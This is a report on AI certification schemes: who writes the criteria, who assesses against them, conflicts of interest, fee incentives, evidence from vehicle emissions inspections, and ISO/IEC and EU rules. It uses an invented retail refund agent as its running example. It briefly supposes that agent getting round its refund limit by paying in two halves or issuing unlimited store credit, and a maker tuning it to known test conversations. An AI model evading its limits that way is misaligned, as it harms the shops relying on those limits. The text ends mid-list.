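# Separating standards-setting from assessment in AI certification schemes

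## The roles in an AI certification scheme

In AI certification, an independent body checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against written requirements and issues a certificate if it meets them. Buyers and regulators want these certificates largely because they cannot inspect the systems themselves. Certification is long established for manufactured goods but new for AI. It is part of a wider trade called AI assurance, which covers any service that measures an AI system and reports how far people can trust it. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies worked in that trade in Britain in 2024, and firms that check other companies' systems made up a relatively small part of it.

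Every certificate depends on two roles. The standards-setter is the body that writes and revises the criteria, meaning the requirements that a system or organisation has to meet. The assessor is the person or body that gathers evidence and decides whether a particular system or organisation meets those criteria. One organisation can fill both roles, and anyone designing an AI scheme has to decide early whether it should.

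Most of the vocabulary comes from standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Their general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020), defines a scheme as a set of rules and procedures that describes the thing under assessment, sets out the requirements and provides the assessment method. The scheme owner is responsible for those rules, and for the mark and the licences to use it. A certification body makes the certification decision and issues the certificate. The scheme owner can be a government authority, a trade association, a single certification body or a group of them.

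### One product from start to finish

Larkfield, an invented company, sells an AI agent that answers messages from online shops' customers, looks up their orders and can pay refunds.

A standards-setter, such as a committee of engineers, retailers and consumer groups, first writes the criteria the agent must meet. One might be that the agent must never pay a refund above the shop's limit, whatever the customer writes. The scheme owner then adds rules on matters such as which bodies may assess, what methods they use and how long a certificate lasts. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft for AI systems, lists 25 properties that a scheme could cover, from accuracy to verifiability. According to the draft, scheme owners would pick only a few at first, and any property that nobody could state in a measurable way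 would probably be dropped from the list. The people who write the criteria therefore decide much of what a certificate means before any assessment begins. For example, a scheme with criteria on refunds and privacy but none on truthfulness could certify an agent that invents delivery dates.

Larkfield then applies to a certification body and becomes its client. Under ISO/IEC 17065 (2012), the standard for product certification bodies, the two sign a legally enforceable agreement. Larkfield promises to give the body access to its records, equipment, staff and subcontractors, to keep a record of complaints about the product's compliance, and to report without delay any change that could affect the product's conformity. If the agent runs on another company's language model, this last promise is hard to keep because Larkfield may not know that the model has changed.

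The assessor plans what to sample, then gathers evidence by reading the design documents, interviewing the people who set refund limits and pulling a batch of conversation logs. A test laboratory, which may be a different company, runs the agent against scripted customers who plead, threaten or pose as the shop's manager, and reports how often the agent kept to the limit. Software may do all of this testing, but under ISO/IEC's (2025) draft revision of its guidelines for schemes (ISO/IEC 17067), the people who created that software or are responsible for its use indirectly perform the assessment.

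Suppose the laboratory finds that the agent refused one refund above the limit but paid the same sum in two halves. Someone has to interpret the criterion to decide whether the agent broke it. Under the draft 17067, if a scheme has a procedure for clarifying ambiguities, competent people should write the explanation and the scheme should make it available to all interested parties. An assessor who settles the question privately for one client has in effect written part of the criteria. This can happen even when separate bodies are responsible for setting standards and assessing against them.

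After the evaluation, a reviewer who took no part in it must go through the whole file. In *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer* (2019), European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, considers the case of a supervisor who sat in on the audit. It replies that an observer normally has no part in the evaluation, but that the exact role needs to be clear. ANAB, an American accreditation body, allows no exceptions to the review and holds that only the certification body can appoint the reviewer, even if an outside firm did the evaluation.

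The next step is the certification decision, which one person or a committee can make under a clause quoted by European Accreditation (2021). Under the draft 17067, the reviewer and the decision-maker may be the same person. If the decision is to certify, the certification body issues a certificate and Larkfield gets a licence to show the mark. The certificate's scope names the product, the scheme, and the criteria with their publication date. The certificate conveys assurance, but it does not by itself give the shops that buy the agent any contractual or legal guarantee.

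What happens after certification varies a lot between schemes. In the lightest type that ISO/IEC describe for products, the certification body examines samples once and does no surveillance (repeat checks to keep the certificate valid). In a much heavier type, it can take samples from the market and the factory, assess the production process and audit the management system. A one-off check suits a kettle better than an agent that its maker updates every few weeks, so an AI scheme has to specify how much Larkfield may change before it needs a new assessment. If surveillance shows that the refund limit no longer holds, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The scheme owner may also run back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of an assessment to see whether the first result stands.

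If Larkfield had been refused certification, it could have appealed. The certification body that made the decision would reconsider it first, and if that did not resolve the matter, the appeal would go to the scheme owner. Where one organisation is both certification body and scheme owner, it handles both stages. Only the client can appeal. A shopper whom the agent misled can complain and expect a response, but the definitions give the shopper no way to ask for the decision to be reconsidered. The formal pressure on a certification body after a decision therefore comes mainly from clients it has refused.

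### Terms that overlap

In the ISO/IEC sense, certification is a third party's statement that something meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. For example, a certification body certifies Larkfield's agent, and an accreditation body accredits the certification body. People often use the two words interchangeably, which obscures the question of who assesses the certification body.

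An audit is a process of gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far the requirements are met. It may lead to a certificate, but a company can be audited without seeking one.

The term "evaluation" causes more confusion. AI developers use it to mean running a model through a set of tests, but in ISO/IEC 17065 it covers everything from planning and sampling to the end of evidence gathering, and excludes the review. Even a specialist text, the 2024 framework for AI schemes, wrongly describes evaluation as evidence gathering plus review. The distinction matters because the rule that keeps the reviewer separate from the evaluation makes sense only if the review is a separate step.

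A rating places a product on a scale, such as A to E or a score out of 100. ISO/IEC 17000 does not define the term. A rating needs several thresholds, whereas a certificate needs only the one between pass and fail. Each additional threshold gives whoever sets it another chance to favour somebody.

Assessment also falls into three kinds, depending on who carries it out. If Larkfield tests its own agent, that is first-party assessment, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. If a chain of shops tests the agent before buying it, that is second-party assessment, because the chain has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also count assessment by regulators acting to protect consumers as second-party. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. This definition doesn't restrict who writes the criteria,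 so a body can write them all, grade Larkfield against them and still be a third party.

### Certifying the company and certifying the product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs its work with AI. A 42001 certificate applies to Larkfield as an organisation, and might rest on findings that Larkfield assesses the risks of its agents, gives someone responsibility for them and follows up. Product certification would cover whether this particular agent keeps to the refund limit.

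Experts disagree about how much the company-level certificate is worth. Notes in the ISO/IEC framework draft record one objection, that a scheme should concentrate on the AI system because an organisation's own objectives and risk assessment may fall short of what other people would accept. The company-level certificate also complicates the question of who sets the standard and who assesses against it. An international committee wrote 42001, but Larkfield itself sets some of the requirements it will be audited against.

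Because nobody can test software exhaustively, there is also a case for certifying the maker's management system as well as the product. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, gives this limit on testing as the reason assessors of medical software under the European Union's former directives expected to examine the maker's full quality system as well as the device. The argument is at least as strong for an agent that accepts any sentence a customer can type. Some contributors to the framework draft wanted both certificates together. Under ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), a product scheme can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 management system certificate to avoid testing the same things twice.

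Management-system certification and product certification are poor substitutes for each other. A shop that sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" beside an AI agent's name learns something about the company selling the agent, but not whether the agent itself meets a standard. For third-party assessment of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, CEN-CENELEC identified ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, as the preferred one.

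### The rulebooks

Five standards come up repeatedly in any discussion of these roles.

- ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services, from the client's application to complaints and appeals. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2012 edition in 2024 and have marked it for revision.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the counterpart for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including quality and information security.
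- ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers the AI knowledge that auditors need, the length of audits and extra limits on advising clients.
- ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for accreditation bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17067 is guidance for schemes and scheme owners. The 2013 edition deals with product certification, and the draft revision extends it to all kinds of scheme. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft in October 2025, with publication listed for March 2027.

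These form a chain of checks. An accreditation body follows 17011 when it examines a certification body, which follows 17065 or 17021-1 when it examines Larkfield. The chain is already in use for AI. In September 2025, UKAS, the British accreditation body, had seven certification bodies close to accreditation for 42001 work and twelve more in progress. Its staff were observing assessments in the UK, the US, China and India.

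The accreditation chain binds certification bodies with requirements ("shall"), but gives scheme owners only recommendations ("should"). ISO/IEC 17065 expressly contains no requirements on how schemes are developed. It also lists "development of certification requirements", alongside evaluation, review and decisions, among the jobs for which a certification body must name a responsible person or group. Under this text, it is ordinary for a certification body to write its own criteria. A designer who wants to separate writing criteria from assessing against them will have to write that into the scheme, since accreditation to 17065 does not require it.

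### Three conflicts of interest

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an honest judgement but have a stake that could bias it, even if the stake has not changed any result. ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. ISO/IEC explain objectivity as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A certification body can be fully independent of Larkfield and still have a stake in the outcome, for instance because it designed the scheme and needs some early passes to attract other clients.

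People tend to run together three conflicts that have different causes and different cures.

A body that sets the criteria and also decides who meets them has a conflict of interest. It may interpret the criteria loosely or strictly to suit itself, or defend a criterion that has worked badly.

The roles of adviser and assessor are combined when a consultant helps Larkfield design its refund controls and then assesses them. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certification body may not offer consultancy to its clients, and neither may other parts of the same legal entity or companies under its control. For AI work, ISO/IEC 42006 also bans advising certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certification body may not carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection".

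Larkfield pays the certification body's fee and may hire a different body next time. ISO/IEC 17065 does not forbid this arrangement, but it requires the certification body not to let financial pressure compromise its impartiality. The body must also tell anyone who asks how it is funded and, in general terms, what it charges.

This report is about certification bodies that both write the criteria and grade applicants against them. Two other conflicts of interest also need attention because they can remain after those roles are separated. Larkfield's scheme could hand the criteria to a committee with its own staff and budget, but the certification body might still have a close business tie to a consultancy that coaches applicants, and Larkfield would still choose and pay the firm that grades it.

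## Why the body that writes the criteria is kept from grading

Some recent proposals for overseeing AI make it a basic rule to separate standards-setting from assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses how American governments might organise independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors that a government approves to check AI systems. One of its four principles is "Those who set rules do not apply them." Legislators would decide which uses of AI need checking, standards-setters would write what the assessors check against, and neither group would carry out assessments. Several different worries motivate this principle, and separation addresses some of them much better than others.

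### How a combined body can go wrong

Suppose that one organisation, Northgate, wrote the criterion that Larkfield's agent must never pay a refund above the shop's limit, then tested the agent and certified it. Six months later, a shopper discovers that the agent will give out any amount as store credit. Either the drafters forgot to cover store credit, or the testers missed a problem they should have caught. If separate organisations had written the criterion and tested the agent, each would have a reason to blame the other, and their dispute would probably reveal much of what went wrong. Because Northgate did both, it is at fault either way. It therefore has an incentive to conclude that Larkfield changed the agent after the test, and nobody outside Northgate has the test records to disprove this.

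Reviewing one's own work is a problem even before anything fails. A tester who helped draft a criterion remembers what the drafters meant by it and may not notice that its wording covers less than that.

Northgate also knows which applicants a revision would help before it makes one. Its assessment staff can see that a dozen clients sit just below the pass mark, and their managers approve next year's pass mark. This can bias the criteria even if everyone is honest. When someone on the drafting committee reasonably asks whether a proposed threshold is achievable, the only data available comes from companies that pay Northgate. The bias can also make the criteria stricter, for instance if large existing clients would welcome a requirement that small newcomers can't afford.

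Private interpretation is possible in any scheme, as with the refund that Larkfield's agent paid in two halves. But an outside assessor who is unsure what a criterion means has to ask the standards-setter, and the exchange leaves a record that the standards-setter can publish. In a combined body, the assessor can settle the question by talking to the colleague who wrote the criterion. After a few dozen assessments, much of the standard that Northgate applies in practice consists of informal agreements that its staff remember.

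That puts any other assessor that Northgate licenses to use its criteria at a disadvantage. The other assessor has only the published text, while Northgate's own assessors also have those conversations and hear about revisions earlier. Northgate could also add a requirement for a test that only its own laboratory runs. Even if Northgate behaves impeccably, a client would have good reason to prefer its assessors, because nobody can overrule their reading of the criteria.

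Larkfield is in the weakest position when it wants to appeal, because Northgate is both certification body and scheme owner and so hears both stages. A different manager might still give a fair hearing to an appeal on the facts, such as a claim that a tester misread a log. An appeal against the criterion is harder. If Larkfield argues that the refund rule makes no sense for an agent that only proposes refunds for a human to approve, Northgate would have to admit that both its rule and its decision were wrong to uphold the appeal. Kalkar and colleagues propose instead that an arbitration authority with binding powers settle disputes over access to information, and that a panel drawn from other approved assessors review disputed findings.

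An outside standards-setter solves some of these problems almost automatically, because Larkfield can take its appeal to a second body and rival assessors all start from the same text. The temptation to write lenient criteria is harder to remove because it depends on who earns what.

### What a looser threshold is worth

Suppose Northgate receives 100 applications and charges $30,000 a year for each certificate in force. Under its present threshold, 60 applicants pass and it earns $1.8 million a year. If it loosens the threshold so that 80 pass, it earns $2.4 million, an extra $600,000 a year for as long as those clients stay.

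Reputational risk looks like a weak restraint here, although it is the usual reason for expecting a certification body not to loosen its threshold. Ignoring the cost of servicing the extra clients, Northgate would have to lose more than 20 of its 80 clients to end up worse off. The extra income arrives with the next invoices, whereas the reputational loss comes later, if buyers ever find out that the threshold moved.

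Northgate could instead be split into an assessor and a standards-setter. The assessor would charge a flat $20,000 for each assessment, whether the applicant passes or fails. The standards-setter would also need income, and one common-sense arrangement is a royalty, here $3,000 a year for each certificate in force.

| Who earns the money, and how | Income if 60 pass | Income if 80 pass | Gain from the looser threshold |
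|---|---|---|---|
| Combined body, $30,000 per certificate | $1,800,000 | $2,400,000 | $600,000 |
| Separate assessor, $20,000 per assessment | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | none directly |
| Separate standards-setter, $3,000 royalty per certificate | $180,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Separate standards-setter, $1,800 per applicant | $180,000 | $180,000 | none directly |

The assessor gains nothing directly from the looser threshold. It could gain indirectly if an easier scheme attracted more applicants the following year, and it could lose business if refused clients took their next product to another firm. But it may also benefit from strictness. If every refused applicant paid for one more attempt, the assessor would collect 40 extra fees under the old threshold and only 20 under the new one.

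The royalty leaves the standards-setter with a reason to loosen the criteria. An extra $60,000 is much less than an extra $600,000, but both are a one-third rise in income, and the standards-setter may have no other income. It also sets the threshold. Separating the two jobs and then financing the standards-setter by royalty would therefore move the conflict of interest from the body that grades to the body that writes the criteria. Charging every applicant, as in the last row of the table, mostly avoids this, though the standards-setter would still want more applicants.

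The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) recommends a label for AI systems built in the public interest, with an independent non-profit setting the standard and an accredited certification body deciding who meets it. It suggests that the mechanism could rely on a fee from certified AI providers. If only certified providers pay and the non-profit depends on the fee, its budget grows with the number of certificates. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund that companies pay into, where assessors' pay would not depend on a favourable result and they would get no bonus for finding more failures.

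### The case for a single body

There are serious reasons to leave the two jobs together, at least for a while.

Separating the two jobs is difficult first because qualified people are scarce. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a field that lacks the established tools, metrics and expertise of financial or healthcare auditing. It cites interviews with 35 auditors that showed existing tools were inadequate for holding anyone accountable. For now, the people who can define a good test of a refund agent are mostly the people who could run one. Limiting each person to one job leaves fewer standards-setters and fewer assessors. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their own scheme do not exist yet or have no mandate for this work, and all of them will need funding.

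Another argument is that separation slows the drafters' learning from tests. The tester who watched Larkfield's agent pay a forbidden refund in two halves knows exactly which sentence to add to the criterion. In a single organisation the tester could tell the drafters over lunch, but with two organisations the tester has to make a submission to a committee. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government review of certification in fields such as aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, lists adaptability among the features of effective schemes and recommends continual monitoring so that schemes can add and refine their metrics.

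Car inspection is a small example of the inconvenience and expense that separation can cause. Some American states have had stations that only test exhaust emissions and leave repairs to other garages. The National Academies note that motorists may then have to go back and forth between the tester and the repairer. Repairers may also feel they need to buy an emissions analyser to check their work, even though they can't earn test fees from it.

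What assessors learn must reach the drafters in enough detail to be useful, but this doesn't strictly require one body to do both jobs. The separated designs are weak at passing on that detail. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, standards-setters receive only anonymous, aggregate insights from assessments. The drafters would learn nothing about payments in two halves from a statistic showing that 12 per cent of refund agents failed. A scheme that separates the roles therefore needs a way to pass on individual cases with the client's name and secrets removed, which is harder when there are so few clients that everyone can guess who they are.

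Speed is perhaps the best argument for combining the two roles. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading AI laboratories. ISO/IEC's revised guidance for certification schemes has about 17 months between the close of voting on the draft and its expected publication, enough time for about eight model releases. A single body could amend a criterion the week after its testers found a gap in it. An independent standards-setter could also be quick, since it doesn't have to work like an international committee, but it would need permanent technical staff, who are in short supply.

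*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes strict audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, carried out by independent auditors with access to confidential information. It says auditors should be able to define evaluation metrics and criteria, not merely validate approaches the companies have already chosen. Taken alone, that sounds like a case for letting the assessor write the standard.

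Brundage and colleagues are worried specifically about a company choosing the test for its own product, and an independent standards-setter would guard against that too. Their auditors would also judge companies against applicable regulations, industry best practice and the companies' own stated policies, none of which the auditors would write. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to oversee this work, modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could revoke auditors' accreditation.

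This last body would also both write standards and apply them, but its clients would be auditors rather than AI companies. The government would approve the standards to keep the body from abusing that position. Kalkar and colleagues would split even this level, so that standards-setting bodies write the requirements for assessors and a different body decides which assessors meet them. The two designs differ on whether a field as small as AI auditing can staff so many institutions, but neither leaves an assessor entirely free to choose the standard it grades against.

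Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should protect their criteria against gaming. If Larkfield knows the exact conversations the testers will use, it can tune the agent to handle those and little else. Somebody has to keep part of the test secret and change it often, and the assessor is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to let the assessor control the test questions, but not obviously a reason to let it set the pass mark.

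### Fixing the criteria outside and leaving the methods to the assessor

One possible compromise is for outsiders to decide what the agent must do and for the assessor to decide how to test whether it does. The assessor's experts can then still invent tests, but nobody grades against a standard they wrote themselves.

Like a threshold, the test method can largely determine whether a system passes. Two assessors applying Larkfield's refund rule could easily reach opposite results if one tries the agent with 200 polite customers and the other uses 20,000, including some who ask for the money in instalments and some who pose as the shop's manager. The first test is easier to pass, so if that assessor is also cheaper and quicker, Larkfield will readily choose it.

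Vehicle emissions testing provides unusually good evidence here, because government sets the limits and in many places private garages do the testing. Pierce and Snyder's 2012 paper, *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counts 27 American states that outsourced inspections to several licensed private firms, against 11 that ran their own facilities. It examines what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. If the garages had simply kept measuring, cars that met the old limit but not the new one should have started to fail, but more than half of them passed immediately after the change. Pierce and Snyder conclude that legitimate repairs cannot explain this, and that it is consistent with garages using their discretion over procedure to help customers pass. They also found a sharp drop in the distribution of results right at the legal limit, as you would expect if inspectors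 nudge borderline cars under it.

So the separate standards-setter moved the threshold, and the assessors undid more than half of the effect on the cars that the change put at risk. (There is something here for supporters of separation too, since the state did tighten the limit. A body that lived off certificates might never have tried.)

California had gone further and controlled much of the method as well. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) describes the inspection market of the early 1990s, when software inside the testing machines directed the procedure and could detect whether the probe was really in the exhaust pipe. Undercover officials also brought in cars rigged to fail, and cited any garage that passed one without repairing it first. Inspectors still had some discretion, since they could warm up the engine, which changes the reading, or be lenient about the equipment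 under the bonnet.

For comparison, Hubbard used about 2,500 inspections a year that state officials carried out at the roadside on cars chosen at random. A pass did not count towards the driver's certificate, and a failure brought no penalty. Holding vehicle characteristics constant, Hubbard estimates that the private inspectors' actions cut the share of cars that failed from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent. There was no such leniency for late-model cars inspected at new-car dealers, which were no less likely to fail there than at the roadside. A warranty covered emissions repairs on these cars, so the customer would not have had to pay for them.

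An exhaust test produces a few numbers from a standard machine. Testing an AI agent involves far more choices, so a lenient assessor has more ways to favor a client and is harder to catch. However, an AI assessor might have dozens of prominent clients, while a garage has thousands of anonymous ones, so a conspicuous failure could hurt the AI assessor more. It would still be rash to assume that having another body write the criteria will keep the grading honest if the assessor can freely choose its methods.

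Kalkar and colleagues try to narrow that freedom without abolishing it. Their standards-setter would specify minimum requirements, including approved testing methods, how to report results and how to treat uncertainty. Separate research institutions would study whether the methods measure what people think they measure. The assessor would have to justify its methods, file a plan before the evaluation, explain any departure from that plan and disclose when no reliable method exists for the question. The advance plan seems the most useful of these for Larkfield's case, because a choice of 200 polite customers would be on record before anyone knew the result.

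### What the car studies separate

The emissions studies show in detail how private assessors behave when their clients want to pass, but they do not test what happens when the same body writes the criteria and grades against them. The state set the limits in all of the studies, so there are no garages that set their own limits to compare with the rest. The garages differ in what else they sell, how they organise their staff and how many competitors they have.

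Many garages that inspected cars also repaired them, but their wish for repeat business outweighed the chance to sell a repair. They did have a reason to fail healthy cars, since more than 90 per cent of cars that failed had their second inspection at the same firm, usually on the same day. But Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that customers were generally able to give inspectors an incentive to help them pass. A later paper shows why. Drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one additional car a month cost a firm an average of $97.69 a month in inspection revenue and $46.71 in profit.

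Banning assessors from consulting may not make them strict. A car inspection station that only does testing can't gain repair work by failing a car, but it still wants the customer to come back, so it has a reason to be lenient.

California nevertheless uses test-only stations. The California Health and Safety Code bars them from all but some minor vehicle repairs. The California Code (2011) also barred them from sending drivers to a repairer in which they had a financial interest. The same law required the state to set performance standards that test-only stations would have to meet before they could certify the cars that the state selects for closer control. The legislators evidently did not think that barring a station from repairs was enough to make it a good one.

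Recent figures give little reason to disagree with them. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025) gives counts from the stations in STAR, a voluntary programme for stations that meet higher performance standards. Among cars that the state directs to such stations, test-only stations issued 88.4 certificates for every 100 initial tests, and stations that also do repairs issued 88.0. Among other cars, the figures were 92.6 and 91.6. The counts are not adjusted for the age or type of car, and a car can fail at one station and get its certificate at another, so they cannot show which kind of station is stricter. They do suggest that the difference isn't huge.

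The performance scores look more informative. A station scores well if the cars it certified pass their next inspection at higher rates than expected. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) compares these scores with roadside back-checks, in which police pick cars at random and officials retest them if the drivers agree. In 2024 and 2025, about 14 per cent of 25,273 cars failed within a year of getting their certificate, and cars from high-scoring stations failed less often than cars from low-scoring ones. Some of those failures are not the station's fault, since parts wear out and the roadside test is a shortened version. California now directs the cars most likely to fail to STAR stations of both kinds, in effect choosing assessors by their results.

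How a firm organises its staff also seems to matter. In Hubbard's data, chain stores failed more cars than independent garages did, and failure rates rose with the number of inspectors a firm employed. Hubbard explains this by noting that an inspector in a large team bears only a small part of the loss when an unhappy customer leaves. *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring* (Pierce and Toffel, 2013) analysed millions of emissions tests from a state that had outsourced its inspections, and found that some combinations of products and services, and some forms of governance, reduced the temptation to be lenient. It points to reputation, customer loyalty, the threat of government sanctions and firms' internal monitoring as the channels. An AI certification body could apply this cheaply by making sure that the people who grade Larkfield neither handle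 its account nor share in the fee.

Competition between assessors may make grading more lenient. Toffel and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found that greater competition went with more lenient inspections. Separating the roles and licensing ten assessors on equal terms would answer the complaint that a combined body shuts out rivals, but it would also let a client such as Larkfield choose the most lenient of the ten. A combined body with a monopoly doesn't risk losing Larkfield to a more lenient competitor. Separating writing from grading could therefore make grading more lenient than before, unless the scheme also limits how clients choose their assessor.

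### Evidence from auditing, labels and AI

Research on other kinds of assessor has the same gap. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel reviewed studies of financial auditors, private inspectors in government programmes and auditors who check working conditions in supply chains. They identify five circumstances associated with leniency: a long relationship with the client, the chance to sell it other services, more competition, direct payment by the client and less training. Having written the standard is not among them. The review supports separating advice from assessment and changing how assessors are paid, but a scheme's designer could do both and still have one body write the standard and grade against it.

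The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American law cited most often on this question, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services, including some kinds of advice, to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI assessors should not sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. But even a well-designed study of the ban would only measure the effect of separating advice from assessment, not the effect of letting assessors write the rules.

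Several well-known labels deliberately separate writing criteria from grading against them, and the Forum on Information and Democracy offers them as models for AI. Fairtrade International owns the label for goods from small producers, while a certifying body, Flocert, investigates and issues the certificates. The Forest Stewardship Council, which dates from 1994, has accredited bodies carry out its audits. The Journalism Trust Initiative has 130 criteria for news organisations, which must assess themselves and then pass to an accredited certification body for an external audit. The initiative covers more than 1,700 outlets in 100 countries.

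These labels show that separation can work for decades and across borders. They provide much less evidence about whether it makes the grading more accurate. The Forum cites studies in which forest certification improved environmental and working conditions, but this doesn't show that having two bodies contributed to the improvement. Testing that would require a similar forestry label run by a single organisation, and even then the comparison would be difficult because the labels differ in so many other ways.

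There are hardly any examples of this separation in AI. One loose example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, where legislators wrote the requirement and auditors applied it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) judges that the law appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. An independent body can still write a poor standard, and auditors cannot widen it afterwards, however independent they are.

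No published study appears to compare AI schemes that combine standards-setting and assessment with schemes that separate them, and the data for one may take some years to arrive. Under California's 2026 law, IVOs are expected to have a state designation by 2028, but developers don't have to use one. The annual audits that Illinois requires of large AI developers also begin in 2028. A scheme owner could run a useful experiment sooner by having the people who wrote its criteria and an outside team with only the published text assess the same twenty agents. Neither team would be told the other's results, and the owner would then publish every case in which they disagreed.

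## Choosing how far apart to place the two functions

The two jobs can be separated to different degrees. Northgate, the combined body in the refund example, could move its drafters to another department, company or organisation, or the state could take over the criteria. The table lists these options from least to most separation.

| Arrangement | Who can change the criteria | Who can overrule a grade | Main added cost | Conflict that survives |
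|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | The team, at any time | The team's own manager | None | The team can bend a criterion to fit a grade |
| One body with internal barriers | A drafting department | An appeals officer in the same body | A second set of staff | The body still earns more if more applicants pass |
| Sister companies under one owner | The standards company | The assessment company, then the standards company if it owns the scheme | Two boards and two sets of accounts | The owner profits from both |
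| Standards-setter that licenses outside assessors | The standards-setter | The standards-setter, on appeal or after a back-check | Licensing, training and back-checks | Royalties reward loose criteria, and clients can look for a lenient assessor |
| Separate bodies under an accreditation body | An outside committee | The certification body, on appeal | Committee time and accreditation fees | The client chooses and pays its assessor |
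| Criteria that the state sets or approves | A legislature, ministry or agency | Often a regulator or court | Public staff and slow rule-making | Companies lobby over the criteria, and may still choose their assessor |

A single team that both sets the criteria and assesses against them can change the criteria fastest, but it may do so after seeing the results. An easy precaution is to publish a dated version of the criteria before each assessment and grade against that version, even if those criteria turn out to be bad.

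With internal barriers, Northgate would give drafting and assessment different managers, keep applicants' results from the drafters until they had fixed the pass mark, and make assessors put questions of interpretation in writing. This should reduce the informal agreements that build up between colleagues. It does little to reduce the financial incentive, because Northgate would still receive the extra $600,000 from a looser threshold. If the drafters want a stricter rule and the assessors warn that a third of the clients would leave, the decision falls to the chief executive, who is responsible for the whole body's income.

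Sister companies at least keep separate accounts, so an outsider has some chance of tracing payments between them, but one owner appoints both boards. BSI is a prominent example, as its group includes both Britain's national standards body and a certifier. Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065 doesn't rule out this arrangement.

Under licensing, the standards-setter authorises assessors it doesn't own. It can repeat a doubtful assessment and overrule it, but may hesitate to punish a big licensee. If one assessor issues 30 of a scheme's 60 certificates and each brings a $3,000 royalty, withdrawing that assessor's licence puts half of the standards-setter's royalty income at risk. An accreditation body is better placed to punish a large assessor because it earns no royalty on certificates, although it does charge the assessors it checks.

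A state can make criteria compulsory, which no private body can do. A state also attracts more lobbying, because loosening one rule would help every company at once.

Most of the cost of an independent standards-setter is fixed. Suppose it needs six technical staff and a small office, at $1.2 million a year. Dividing that among Northgate's 60 certificates would add $20,000 to the $30,000 fee for each. With 600 certificates, it would add $2,000. A small scheme that can't afford its own standards-setter may still be able to adopt criteria that somebody else maintains.

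### The ISO/IEC 42001 chain

Certifiers in many countries assess AI management systems against one international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A joint ISO/IEC committee, SC 42, wrote it and is responsible for revising it. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a software trade group, counts more than 20 AI standards from that committee. National standards bodies vote on the committee's drafts, which pass if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO and IEC do not certify anyone. A certifier that finds 42001 inconvenient can lobby its national committee, but it cannot change the text for a client.

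Larkfield has more discretion under 42001, because a company writes its own statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. Larkfield might leave out the control on giving outsiders a way to report harm, arguing that the shops already handle complaints. The auditor can reject that reasoning, but the discussion starts from Larkfield's statement.

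If Larkfield appeals, the certification body hears the case itself, using people who had no part in the original decision. If an accreditation body such as UKAS finds a certification body's audits too lenient, it can demand corrections or suspend the accreditation, but it does not regrade Larkfield. Larkfield could also buy a 42001 certificate from an unaccredited firm, so a careful shop has to look for the accreditation mark as well as the standard's number.

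Extending accreditation to AI raised the question of who writes the rules for assessing the certification bodies themselves. UKAS set up a technical advisory committee to define what good certification of AI management systems looks like. It also arranged for the certification bodies in the first phase to help shape how it would apply ISO/IEC 17021-1 to this work, so they helped decide how they would be assessed. That was probably the practical choice when so few people knew the subject, and the published standards limited how far anyone could skew the rules.

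### Harmonised standards and notified bodies in the EU

The EU gives its criteria legal backing. Its AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn these requirements into detailed harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If the standards organisations fail to deliver a standard, or their standard does too little to protect fundamental rights, the Commission can write common specifications instead.

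The assessors are called notified bodies, because a member state approves them and notifies the Commission. Article 31 of the Act sets out their independence rules:

- A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system.
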